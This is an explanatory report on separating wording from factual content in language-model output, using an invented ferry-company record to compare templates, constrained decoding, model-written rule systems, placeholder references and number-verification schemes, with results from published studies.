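# Separating Wording from Factual Content in Language Model Output

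## What it means to separate wording from facts

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It supplies the grammar, vocabulary and tone, but also facts, which it absorbed from its training text and which may be wrong. Separating wording from facts means that the model still writes the sentences, but the names, numbers and dates come from a *fact store*, which is a trusted table, database, knowledge base or document collection that a person can open and check. Errors in the fact store will still make the text wrong, but someone can find and correct them there.

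Separating wording from facts is older than today's language models. On 17 March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a small earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes because a program filled in a prewritten template with the time, place and strength. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) cites this as an example of *data-to-text generation*, the writing of prose from structured data, and lists weather forecasts, football reports and patient summaries among its other uses.

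### One record, written out three ways

Take an invented company, Norvale Ferries, whose record holds four values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| operator | Norvale Ferries |
| passengers_2024 | 1.20 million |
| passengers_2025 | 1.26 million |
| fare_rise (2024 to 2025) | 4% |

The oldest way to turn this into prose is a *template*, a text with fixed words and one or more *slots*, each reserved for one value from the fact store:

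> {operator} carried {passengers_2025} passengers in 2025 and {passengers_2024} in 2024. Fares rose by {fare_rise}.

Software fills the template's slots to produce "Norvale Ferries carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025 and 1.20 million in 2024. Fares rose by 4%." The text is stiff, but a person has read every fixed word in advance. This template works only for years when fares rose, so a fare cut would need a different one.

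A model can also write the sentence and leave the values out. Where a value belongs it writes a *placeholder*, a symbol that ordinary software later replaces with the value:

> Passenger numbers at OPERATOR climbed to PASSENGERS_2025 in 2025, from PASSENGERS_2024 the year before, even as fares rose by FARE_RISE.

This reads better, and the model cannot have mistyped the figures because the software inserted them. The model still chooses the words around the placeholders, called the *connecting text*. "Climbed" happens to fit this record, but if the 2025 figure had been 1.14 million, the software would still have inserted it after "climbed to".

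Finally, a model with the whole record in front of it and freedom to write might produce this:

> Norvale Ferries enjoyed a strong 2025. Passenger numbers grew by 6% to 1.26 million after the company added summer sailings, and travellers shrugged off a 4% rise in fares.

It reads the most naturally of the three, and two of its figures are correct. But its growth figure is wrong, because 1.26 divided by 1.20 is 1.05, an increase of 5%. The record contains nothing about summer sailings or what travellers thought of the fares. "Strong" is a judgement that would need, at least, a comparison with other ferry companies. A reader without the record can't tell the copied figures from the invented material.

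### "What to say" and "how to say it"

Researchers distinguished content from wording in the 1970s. Thompson (1977), in *Strategy and tactics*, sketched a computer model of language production, and the field came to call choosing what to convey "strategy" and choosing how to express it "tactics". McKeown's *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (1982) described an early working system that answered questions about a US naval research database of vehicles and weapons. One part of the program selected propositions from the database and arranged them into a formal message. A separate "tactical component" then used a grammar to translate the finished message into English. For example, the system turned an entry that classed two kinds of vessel as ships travelling on the surface into "The ocean escort and the cruiser are surface ships."

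By 1994 this had become the usual design. Reiter, in *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, compared five systems built on quite different theories of language and found the same one-way pipeline in each, with every stage handing its result to the next and hearing nothing back. Reiter and Dale, in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, later divided the work into six tasks, which are easy to follow on the Norvale record:

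1. Content selection picks the passenger and fare figures and leaves out whatever else the database holds.
2. Ordering puts passengers before fares.
3. Sentence planning decides that the two passenger totals share a sentence.
4. Word choice settles on "climbed" or "rose".
5. Reference, which many systems treat as part of sentence planning, decides between "Norvale Ferries" and "the company".
6. Realisation applies the grammar: tense, agreement, word order, punctuation.

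Facts enter at the first step, and the later ones only express them.

The one-way design was attractive partly for practical reasons. A one-way line of N modules has N − 1 connections to debug, whereas a system in which every module communicates with every other has N(N − 1). With five modules, that is 4 connections rather than 20. Critics replied that some choices need information from both early and late modules. In French, *le* and *la* both shrink to *l'* before a vowel, so a program that chooses a pronoun early cannot check whether the reader will be able to tell what it refers to. Reiter accepted that such objections had some truth but thought the remedy would be too much work to build, and all five systems had kept the one-way design.

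The design assumes that wording can change without changing the facts. Reiter writes in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* that merging sentences, substituting pronouns and adding linking words "do not change the information content of the text". That holds for Reiter's example, in which "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" become one sentence. The assumption is harder to maintain for word choice. Gatt and Krahmer point out that "to score a goal" is an unfortunate description of an own goal, and that some systems choose words to convey an attitude to the event.

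### Why a language model runs the two together

Neural networks did away with the stages. Harkous, Groves and Saffari, in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, describe the change as it stood in 2020. A pipeline needs separate training data for each step, and its errors accumulate along the way, while an "end-to-end" model learns from pairs of data and finished text and does everything at once. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; the model they used had a vocabulary of about 50,000. At each step the model takes the data and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text t₁ … tₘ, given data d, is the product of these steps:

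P(t₁ … tₘ | d) = P(t₁ | d) × P(t₂ | d, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | d, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next in the training text becomes more probable. The calculation doesn't separately measure whether the text is true. In an example from Dušek (2023), *Robust Data-to-text Generation with Pretrained Language Models*, the reference sentence is "Blue Spice is expensive". Training penalises a model for giving a high probability to either "pricey" or "cheap" as the last word, although "pricey" is right and "cheap" is false. When a model writes "grew by 6%", it produces the "6" by the same computation as the "grew".

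The weights also mix the two kinds of knowledge. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) illustrates this with a sentence giving Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother. The general knowledge that people have mothers and are born somewhere is useful in many other sentences, while the date and the names are useful in very few. Ordinary training stores both across the same billions of weights, which makes a single fact hard to inspect, correct or delete.

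*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that linguistic competence levelled off at around 5 to 7 billion weights, while stored factual knowledge kept improving. This is some evidence that the two need not grow together, and it suggests that a fairly small model could handle the wording if the facts came from elsewhere. It does not provide a way of getting the facts out of a model that already contains them.

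### Why documents in the prompt are not enough

The common remedy is *retrieval*. Software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt, the text from which the model continues. The model then writes as before and, as Zhao and colleagues note, has to extract the relevant information implicitly. A passage giving 1.26 million makes those tokens much more likely, but the model can still produce any other token. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites work showing that even leading models frequently ignored a retrieved passage that conflicted with information stored in their weights.

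*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested this without the complication of a bad search. It gave several models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions. An answer failed if it contradicted the passages or added a clinical claim they did not support, but not if it left something out or declined to answer. Depending on the instructions, Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, failed in 1.0 to 3.7% of answers, and Gemma 3n, small enough for a tablet, in 6.3 to 6.7%. These figures are best read as minimums, because when a second automated judge reread small samples of the answers that had passed, the extrapolated failure rates ranged from 19% to 96%. *MAM-AI* sets those higher rates aside because they penalise long answers for medically sound elaboration missing from the three passages. That objection is fair when measuring patient safety, but sound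 elaboration is still an addition when measuring whether a model kept to its source.

Other tests give very different numbers. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ten scientific documents per question and found that only about 56% and 55% of their claims were grounded in those documents. They attribute most of the remainder to pre-trained knowledge. They used 47 questions and a single uncalibrated AI judge, and they prompted the models for a synthesis, which encourages additions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness of 0.89 to 0.90 under an explicit instruction to use only the retrieved passages, whichever search method supplied them. However, that score penalises only contradictions, and a run with no passages at all reached 0.98. Differences in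 tasks and scoring rules probably account for much of the spread, though no model given passages had a perfect score.

### Hard and soft separation

In a *hard separation*, software inserts the value, so the model cannot alter it. The template and the placeholder version of the Norvale text both work this way. In a *soft separation*, the model writes the value itself, and only instructions, training or a later check keep it unchanged. An example is retrieval with an instruction to add nothing.

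The terms "soft separation" and "hard separation" describe which errors are possible, not how often they occur. Under soft separation, a good model may copy "1.26 million" correctly ten thousand times, but the design still allows it to write "1.62 million". Hard separation prevents this error because software copies the value from the store into the text. The model can still choose the wrong value, though. If it writes PASSENGERS_2024 in a sentence about 2025, the software will insert the 2024 figure.

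### Support, entailment and hallucination

Researchers judge the words around a value using entailment, a relation from logic. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The Norvale record entails "Norvale carried more passengers in 2025 than in 2024" and contradicts "passenger numbers grew by 6%". It is neutral on the summer sailings because it neither establishes nor excludes them. Dušek checks whether the data entail the text, which would mean the model added nothing, and whether the text entails the data, which would mean it left nothing out.

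The popular term *hallucination* covers two faults. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes output that conflicts with the real world from output that contradicts the supplied material or invents details beyond it. A model can get better at avoiding one fault and worse at avoiding the other. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2 for answering from memory and 74.2 for keeping to a given document. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4 and 69.0.

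In this report, an *unsupported claim* is anything a text conveys that its fact store or cited source does not support, whether or not it is true. Norvale may well have added summer sailings, but the claim is still unsupported. This strict definition lets anyone verify a claim by inspecting the documents alone. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) gives the same reason for a similar rule.

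### Three guarantees

A system that separates wording from facts might promise that each value is the stored one, that each sentence is supported, or that the reader is not misled. These promises come apart even on a record as small as Norvale's:

| Sentence | Value is the stored one | Sentence is supported | Reader is not misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale carried 1.26 million passengers in 2025 and 1.20 million in 2024. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
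| Passenger numbers fell to 1.26 million in 2025. | Yes | No | No |
| Passenger numbers rose by 5% in 2025. | No: no field holds 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Norvale put fares up 4%, and passenger numbers climbed to 1.26 million. | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Real systems produce errors like the one in the second row. Dušek shows a pipeline that wrote accurate sentences from templates and then used neural models to merge them. Two of the template sentences stated that the Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome. The merged sentence stated that the car was assembled "in Italy's capital, Rome", which kept every name but made a claim that was not in the data.

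In the last row, both halves of the sentence match the record. Together they suggest that the fare rise did no harm, or even that it helped, but the record contains neither claim. Such inferences are called implicatures. A sentence can also take something for granted, which is called a presupposition. For example, "Norvale's recovery continued" presupposes an earlier slump. Hard separation guarantees the stored value by construction, and an entailment check can test a sentence against the record, though it makes some errors. Whether a reader is misled also depends partly on what that reader infers, which the record does not include.

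## Templates, rules and grammars that fix the content

A person can check every fixed word of a template like Norvale's in advance, but a large database may need hundreds of templates, and writing them by hand is slow. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by having a language model do part of it, while leaving the model little or no freedom over content when the finished text is produced.

### Turning a model into a list of templates

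In *TempLM* (2023), Zhang, Lee and colleagues started from BART, a small language model, and *fine-tuned* it, which means that they trained it further on examples of one task. The task was to describe restaurants from records with up to eight fields, such as name, type of food and customer rating. They then extracted templates from the model:

1. The model describes many records, including new ones that software makes by recombining old ones. One description might be "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant with a so-so rating."
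2. Software replaces the record's values with slots, giving "[name] is a [food] restaurant with a so-so rating." It misses "so-so" because the record gives the rating as "3 out of 5".
3. Software fills the template from other records with the same fields and computes how probable the model finds each result. "So-so" is improbable for a restaurant rated 5 out of 5, so this template scores badly. The five best templates for each combination of fields survive.
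4. If a survivor still contains a phrase that suits only some records, software cuts it out. A second model proposes a replacement that has to suit many records at once, and the replacement may be a slot.

The score in the third step is the average of log p(F(t, d′) | d′) over the other records d′, where F(t, d′) is template t filled from record d′ and p is the model's probability. The process left about 470 templates. At run time, software fills the templates that match the record's fields, and the model picks the most probable result. The model can also choose between variants of a value, such as "high" and "5 out of 5", but it cannot add other words.

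On ordinary test records, TempLM made no errors, while BART made six on average. TempLM scored lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts (61.5 versus 66.2). The better-known result comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues filled five of the fields with well-known names from the internet that were not in the training data, such as a McDonald's in Central Park. They checked the outputs for the resulting 54 records by hand. BART's outputs were unfaithful for 45 of the records (83.3%), including one that began "Central park is a restaurant", while none of TempLM's were unfaithful.

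A template should pass this test because its slots accept any name. The 83% figure is weaker evidence about language models in general, because BART had learned the task from only 1,090 descriptions, and KGPT, a model with extra training on structured facts, failed on 16.6% of the same records.

About 5% of the final templates still contained a literal value that belonged in a slot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a person read the whole list before use, which is realistic for 470 sentences, and they accept less varied language in return. To test how hard the templates are to write by hand, they gave ten volunteers half an hour each to write templates for biographies of either writers or spies. For both occupations, the volunteers' pooled templates produced text less similar to the reference biographies than TempLM's did.

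### Splitting a summary into facts and a template

A fixed list of templates suits records with a few predictable fields. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2024) addresses a less structured task, writing a short encyclopedia-style introduction to a footballer or an artist from a collection of web pages. Its system, SlotSum, writes a new template for each person, so nobody can read the templates in advance.

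A fine-tuned model reads the pages and writes a template with named slots, such as "fullname" and "birth_date". A second model reads the same pages and predicts a value for each slot. Software then looks for each slot's name in a trusted list of facts about the person and overwrites the prediction if it finds a match. Where there was no match, Zhu and colleagues tried leaving the slot blank and tried keeping the prediction. For comparison, they also ran the system without the fact list.

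| System | Score on FactCC, an automatic check for conflicts with the source pages (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 0.416 |
| SlotSum, unmatched slots left blank | 0.585 |
| SlotSum, unmatched slots predicted | 0.559 |
| SlotSum, every slot predicted | 0.207 |

Without the fact list, the template did worse than ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues infer that slots lead the system to look for more facts, and that the second model invents them when the pages do not provide them. For example, a template may have a slot for a birth date that no page gives.

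Another SlotSum experiment weakens the case for separating wording from facts. When the models' input included the complete fact list, ordinary BART, which does not separate the two, scored 0.842, while SlotSum scored 0.787 at best. On this measure, then, much of the benefit came from having the facts.

SlotSum wrote a template that called the Spanish footballer Marc Muniesa Martínez "a portuguese professional footballer", and software then inserted his correct name, date of birth and club around the false nationality. The error came from how Zhu and colleagues made their training templates. Software turned a phrase in a reference summary into a slot only if it closely matched an entry in the fact list, and left everything else as wording. The resulting templates had about three slots each. When the fact list had no nationality, the nationality stayed in the fixed text, so the model learned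 to write nationalities into its templates.

### A grammar of truthful replies

SlotSum checks the slots but does not constrain the text the model writes between them. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that also constrains this text. The system answers questions about a user's calendar. When the user asks "Do I have any meetings tomorrow", one component translates the question into a small program that searches the calendar for tomorrow's date and tests whether the search found anything. Running the program produces a *dataflow graph*, a record of each step and its result, and the reply may describe only what this graph contains.

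People write rules for describing the steps. Each rule names the kind of phrase it produces, contains a piece of Python code that tests whether it applies, and supplies a template. One rule applies to any search for events on a date. Its code counts the events and fetches the first, and its template reads "I found {num} event {date}. It's {event}." Other rules supply ways of wording the date and the event. Fang and colleagues call this process *dataflow transduction*. Its output is a *context-free grammar*, a set of replacement rules that defines which sentences are possible. For an invented calendar with one meeting tomorrow, a simplified grammar might be:

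```
REPLY → Yes.
REPLY → Yes, I found one NOUN DATE.
REPLY → Yes, I found one NOUN DATE. It's EVENT.
NOUN  → event | events
DATE  → tomorrow | on Tuesday
EVENT → "Budget review" | "Budget review" at 3:00 PM
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives. All 13 replies that this grammar allows match the calendar, but six contain the phrase "one events". Fang and colleagues recommend leaving such grammatical choices to the model, because rules that cover every grammatical detail become complicated to write and maintain.

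The model then chooses a reply by *constrained decoding*. Software keeps up to five partial replies at a time. For each one, it finds the next words that could still lead to a complete reply under the grammar and rules out all others. It then keeps the five most probable extensions and repeats the process. After "Yes, I found one", for example, only "event" and "events" remain, and a competent model gives "event" the higher probability. The model cannot write 4:00 PM because the grammar does not allow it. For the next question, the software builds a new grammar from a new graph.

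Fang and colleagues wrote 187 rules "in a matter of hours", enough to produce the reference replies to about 10,000 calendar questions. They chose questions that the rules covered and could look at the test examples while writing, so the experiment does not show how often a new question would fall outside the rules. Crowd workers then judged replies to 297 of the questions:

| Replies | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
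|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The random replies were truthful but often ungrammatical, while the unconstrained model's replies were grammatical but often untruthful. The reference replies scored below 100% for truthfulness because of faulty data, workers' mistakes and tied votes, so the combined system scored about as high as this test allowed. Fang and colleagues themselves compared 100 of the replies with the references and found 19 untruths from the unconstrained model and none from the constrained one.

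Removing the calendar results from the model's prompt lowered the share of replies that exactly matched the reference from 47% to 27% without the grammar, but only from 56% to 54% with it. This is good evidence that the facts were coming from the grammar rather than the model.

The guarantee depends on the rules being right. The rule quoted above doesn't check that there is only one event, so it can produce "I found 2 event on Monday" and then describe the first as if there were no other. The guarantee also covers only what the program did, which may not be what the user wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a speech recognition error leads the assistant to book a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. A short confirmation would be true but hide the mistake, so a designer may want a rule that requires the person's name in the reply.

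The model can also choose a true reply of little use. When asked to find any events during the previous March, the constrained system answered "Looks like it." The reference reply gave the event's name, date and time. In the sample of 100, the constrained system gave 11 replies that left out information in the reference, and the unconstrained model gave 3. Seven of those 11 replies were to questions that the unconstrained model had answered with a false statement.

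### Grammars that fix only the form

Constrained decoding has since become an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* explains how developers can supply a context-free grammar that the model's output must match. The grammar usually describes a format, such as the syntax of a programming language. It guarantees that the output follows this format, but not that the values in it are true.

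A grammar can even make the content worse. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, trace the problem to what happens after software has ruled out the forbidden tokens. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones so that they add up to one:

P(t | grammar) = P(t) / (sum of P(v) over all allowed tokens v)

Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to forbidden tokens, 2% to one allowed token and 1% to another. Rescaling raises the two allowed tokens to 67% and 33%, so a very weak preference now determines the sentence. In the paper's example, a model gives high probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The model then chooses "real" and produces "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed the correct "major success". With the calendar grammar, the same problem could produce a clumsy or unhelpful reply but not a false one, because every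 reply the grammar allows is true. Tuccio and colleagues reduced the problem by training models under the grammar, which raised scores on three tasks by an average of 9.8 points over simple constrained decoding.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) constrains the facts and leaves the rest of the text free. It stores 800 million facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, in a *prefix tree*, in which each path from the root spells out one fact token by token. The model reasons in ordinary prose until it writes the command "Fact:", after which it can only follow a path in the tree. In one example, it has written "Danny Boyle" and would continue with "born". No stored fact about Boyle continues that way, so it writes "date of birth" instead and follows the tree to 1956-10-20. The tree takes up 95 gigabytes and adds about 1% to generation time.

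This works like hard separation for the retrieved fact itself, but the model still chooses which fact to retrieve and writes the final answer freely, so the answer has only soft separation. The prompt also lets the model assume that an event did not happen if it finds no proof that it did, so a gap in Wikidata can lead to an unsupported claim.

### Having a model write the generator

People wrote the calendar rules in only hours, but Fang and colleagues expect writing rules for complex domains to be laborious. A language model can now write such rules as program code, which then produces the final text without the model. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, tried this on WebNLG, a standard collection of subject-relation-object triples paired with human-written descriptions. A typical input is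 (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756).

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, wrote the rules as Python code. It was given a set of subject-relation-object triples and its description, and prompted for code that would produce the description and also work for other names and values. Software ran the code and accepted it if the output was within a few characters of the description. Otherwise the model received the faulty output and had two attempts to correct the code, followed by one fresh start. In about seven hours this produced 3,408 rules, each for a particular set of relations. The model then generated further examples and wrote about 110,000 more rules, which hardly changed the test scores. At run time, software selects the rule that fits the input. If none fits, it splits the input into smaller sets, and as a last resort it prints the bare subject, relation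 and object.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, dropped the human-written descriptions. They divided the work among five *agents*, most of them language models with separate instructions:

1. The Test Engineer invents sets of triples until at least three tests cover each relation.
2. The Software Architect designs the program as a list of functions.
3. The Software Engineer writes the functions one at a time.
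4. The Evaluator runs the program on the tests, and a language model judges whether each output expresses all the input and nothing else. It stops after five failures.
5. The Code Analyst reads the failures and either sends particular functions back to the Engineer or sends the whole design back to the Architect.

The loop ends when the program passes every test or after a maximum of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. The programs average 168 lines, and 16 of them cover WebNLG, one for each subject area.

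In both studies, language specialists compared the results with fine-tuned BART and with a Llama model that wrote directly from the triples. They judged 75 outputs per system in the first study and 100 in the second:

| Study and system | Unsupported facts | Omissions | Disfluent | Time for the WebNLG test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warczyński and colleagues: BART | 33% | 19% | 16% | 249 s on a GPU |
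| Warczyński and colleagues: Llama 3, writing directly | 7% | 7% | 19% | 6,360 s on a GPU |
| Warczyński and colleagues: rules by Llama 3 | 13% | 8% | 13% | 3 s on a CPU |
| Lango and Dušek: BART | 40% | 25% | 20% | 249 s on a GPU |
| Lango and Dušek: Llama 3.3, writing directly | 5% | 6% | 22% | 6,360 s on a GPU |
| Lango and Dušek: program by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 6% | 19% | 7 s on a CPU |

The gain in speed is clear, and it does not require a GPU, the specialised chip that language models normally need. The gain in accuracy is less certain. In the first study, Llama 3 added unsupported facts less often when it wrote the text itself than when it wrote the rules. In the second, the program added no unsupported facts, but GPT-4.1 wrote the program and Llama 3.3 wrote the comparison texts, so the better result may partly reflect a better model. A true rate of up to about 3% is also compatible with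 finding none in 100 outputs.

Lango and Dušek tested Llama 3.3 both as a writer of programs that generate text and as a direct writer of text, and also used it as an automatic judge. On WebNLG, the judge found additions in 4.9% of the programs' outputs and 4.4% of the direct texts, so using programs brought no advantage. They did help on *counterfactual* data, made by swapping names between records so that the triples are no longer true of the world. There, the judge found additions in 20.9% of the direct texts but only 7.0% of the programs' outputs. This is probably because the model adds facts about real people and places that it learned in training, while a short Python program doesn't contain such facts. However, the programs' outputs were less fluent on this data, with only 42% judged grammatical, compared with 82% of the direct texts.

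Both papers acknowledge that their systems may still produce non-factual text. The program runs without the language model, but the model's wording remains in the code. One of Llama 3's rules takes a person's birth date, birthplace, university and award, and ends "He won the prestigious {award}". The program will insert the right award, but it will refer to every winner as "he" and describe every award as prestigious. Another rule, written from an example about a web company, states that any company with an industry and a product "offers applications" in that industry.

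The tests also miss some errors. Warczyński and colleagues accepted a rule if it reproduced a given description, but they suspect that some of the model-written descriptions contained unsupported facts. In the later system, a language model decides whether a test has passed, and a program can reach the round limit while still failing some tests. Programs that ran without trouble on WebNLG produced errors on other datasets with different date formats.

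Such mistakes are at least easy to find and repair. Lango and Dušek highlighted a random word in each of 25 outputs, and two software engineers found the line of code responsible in under 10 seconds on average. In the earlier study, a programmer needed about three minutes to correct a rule that had produced an unsupported claim. Deleting "prestigious" from the award rule removes the word from every later text that uses the rule.

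## Placeholders filled after the model has written

Prepared templates and programs suit records that keep arriving in the same form. For a one-off request, a model can write new text with placeholders, which software fills once the model has finished. ReFactX, by contrast, looks up facts while the model is still writing. In related designs, either the model writes the value and software checks it, or the model names a passage and software copies it.

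### References in place of values

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple version called SymGen. The prompt contains the data and an instruction to write a field's name in double braces wherever the model would otherwise write the field's value. The notation comes from Jinja, a common language for web page templates. Training data probably contains enough Jinja for models to write it on request, so SymGen needs no fine-tuning.

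If the Norvale record stores its passenger totals as plain numbers in millions, a model might write:

```
Passenger numbers at {{ operator }} climbed
{{ ((passengers_2025 / passengers_2024 - 1) * 100) | round | int }}%
to {{ passengers_2025 }} million in 2025.
```

Software then works through the text:

1. It looks up `operator` and inserts "Norvale Ferries".
2. It calculates 1.26 / 1.20 − 1 = 0.05, multiplies by 100, rounds the result and inserts "5".
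3. It looks up `passengers_2025` and inserts "1.26".

The reader sees "Passenger numbers at Norvale Ferries climbed 5% to 1.26 million in 2025" and can hover over a number to see its source.

The 5% isn't in any field. Software calculated it, so the arithmetic is right, but the model still chooses the formula. If the model swaps the two years, the sentence will read "climbed -5%", which a reader would notice. If it divides the increase by the 2025 total instead of the 2024 total, the result is 4.8%, which also rounds to 5%. The sentence is then correct for this record, but the same formula could give a wrong figure for another record.

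Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prompted models either to write the text and its references together (*direct* prompting) or to write ordinary prose first and then rewrite it with references (*indirect* prompting). Indirect prompting should preserve the quality of ordinary prose, but the model has to write about twice as many tokens. They used indirect prompting only with GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 often put references into the first draft despite its instructions.

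A reference fails if the model misspells a field, for example as `passenger_2025`, and the reader then sees "undefined". If an expression breaks Jinja's grammar, the software cannot process any of the text and displays "The text is not available." In tests on biographies and basketball summaries, at most 4% of texts contained a failed reference and at most 2% could not be displayed at all. On 32 questions about company finances, however, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it had to write references without seeing any examples. Some answers referred to the right numbers but picked the wrong one as the largest. Most of the faulty references involved a single field, 50DayMovingAverage, whose name begins with a digit. GPT-4's share of acceptable answers to the same questions fell only from 94% to 88%.

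References also reproduce errors in the fact store. One test record gave a fictional German theologian's language as "Germany". GPT-4 corrected this in its first draft, writing "He wrote in German". It then replaced "German" with a reference, so the software would print "He wrote in Germany". The first draft reads better, but it hides the mistake from whoever maintains the record.

### Accuracy, fluency and time spent checking

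The basketball summaries were the hardest test because each game's record had about 640 fields. For 20 games, three of the researchers judged whether each reference pointed to the field its sentence required. The references were correct in 99.77% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, software searched the finished text for each value in the record and linked every match to that value's field. Only 35.40% of those links were correct for GPT-3.5's summaries and 46.10% for GPT-4's. A 7 in a summary might be one player's rebounds, another's assists or a team's wins, so the number alone does not identify its field.

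Writing references made the summaries less like those written by people. This table gives BLEU scores for 100 games:

| Model and prompt | Ordinary prose | Direct references | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no example | 5.87 | 5.07 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 12.26 | 9.10 | Not tested |
| GPT-4, no example | 4.94 | 2.24 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4, one example | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

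Indirect prompting recovered most of GPT-4's loss. GPT-4 scored higher with references than without them on biographies, whose records had only about 19 fields, so the difficulty seems to come from large, complicated records rather than from references themselves. BLEU scores are only a rough measure of fluency.

SymGen was mainly meant to make text easier for people to check. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to each compare four basketball summaries with the data. Two of the summaries had source links, which showed where a number came from when the reader hovered over it. The links cut the average time to reach a decision by about 20%, from 2.50 minutes to 1.98. Participants found no more errors with the links, but they felt slightly more confident.

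That result is modest because the links should expose the kind of error tested. The researchers created each error by replacing a reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. Hovering over a player's supposed 38 points, for instance, might reveal that the number was a team's shooting percentage. The study did not test whether links help people notice false statements in the connecting text, which has no links.

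### Computing the words, or hiding the values

Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, replace connecting text such as "climbed" with expressions too, so that it changes with the data. In Jinja, the verb could become:

```
{{ "climbed" if passengers_2025 > passengers_2024 else "fell" }}
```

Their tool uses a programming language called Fluid, which keeps track of the data behind each result. It starts from a finished text:

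1. One model marks phrases that software could compute, such as "better than", "largest" or "growing".
2. The author selects a phrase, and another model writes an expression for it.
3. Software runs the expression and compares the result with the original phrase. If there is an error or a mismatch, the model tries again, up to a set limit.
4. The author looks at the data that the new phrase highlights and accepts or rejects the expression.

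A mismatch may mean that the original text was wrong. If an author had written that Norvale's passenger numbers "grew by 6%", the correct expression would return 5%, and the author could adopt that figure. A match does not prove that the expression is right, as the 4.8% formula showed. Piscitelli and colleagues therefore also tested expressions on altered data, where a formula that had been right by coincidence would fail. They found that GPT-4o often produced expressions equivalent to their own. But the method works only for words that can be defined in terms of the data, and there is no formula in the Norvale record for "travellers shrugged off a 4% rise in fares".

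Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a stricter design in which the model never receives the value. Suppose an applicant asks what it costs to apply to a university. The prompt gives the application fee as the topic of the sentence but leaves out the amount. The model returns the words that go before and after the amount, and software puts "CHF 250" between them. The software rejects those words if they contain a digit, to keep the model from placing a competing figure beside the correct one. The check searches only for the characters 0 to 9, so a number written out as "fifty" would pass.

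Hiding the value limits what the model can write. A model that has not seen Norvale's totals cannot tell whether passenger numbers rose or fell, so it has to use neutral wording or leave the verb to software. Showing it the totals lets it choose a suitable verb, but also lets it type a value without using a placeholder, and hard separation does not protect values typed this way. In one of the SymGen samples, GPT-4 copied the names of two awards directly into the text and counted the person's children itself.

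Handschuh and colleagues have not measured how well their design works. Their nearest evidence comes from a program that a hackathon team wrote in October 2026 to produce civil protection alerts. A small model filled slots built by software, and 99% of 120 alerts contained all the facts and the official name of the hazard word for word. When the same model translated the alerts freely, 45% did. The model could see the facts and software checked them afterwards, so the result supports combining slots with checking but does not show whether hiding the values from the model helps.

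### Checking a number the model wrote

With *Proof-Carrying Numbers*, the model writes the number itself and attaches an identifier that lets software check it. Under the definitions used here, this is soft separation with a strict check. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, developed it at the World Bank, which publishes economic statistics for most countries. A question about a statistic goes through four steps:

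1. A data service returns the value as a *claim*, a record that gives the indicator, country, date, value and unit, along with an identifier.
2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag with the identifier of its claim. Solatorio calls this a *claim-bound token*.
3. The program that displays the answer finds the claim and compares the two numbers under a *verification policy*, which sets out the differences it will accept.
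4. The program adds a verified mark if the comparison succeeds and a warning if it fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

A policy can include any of these rules:

| Rule | A number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounding | Both numbers round to the same value at a chosen precision | 6 for 5.7, to the nearest whole number |
| Alias | The numbers agree after a permitted change of scale | 1.26 million for 1,260,000 |
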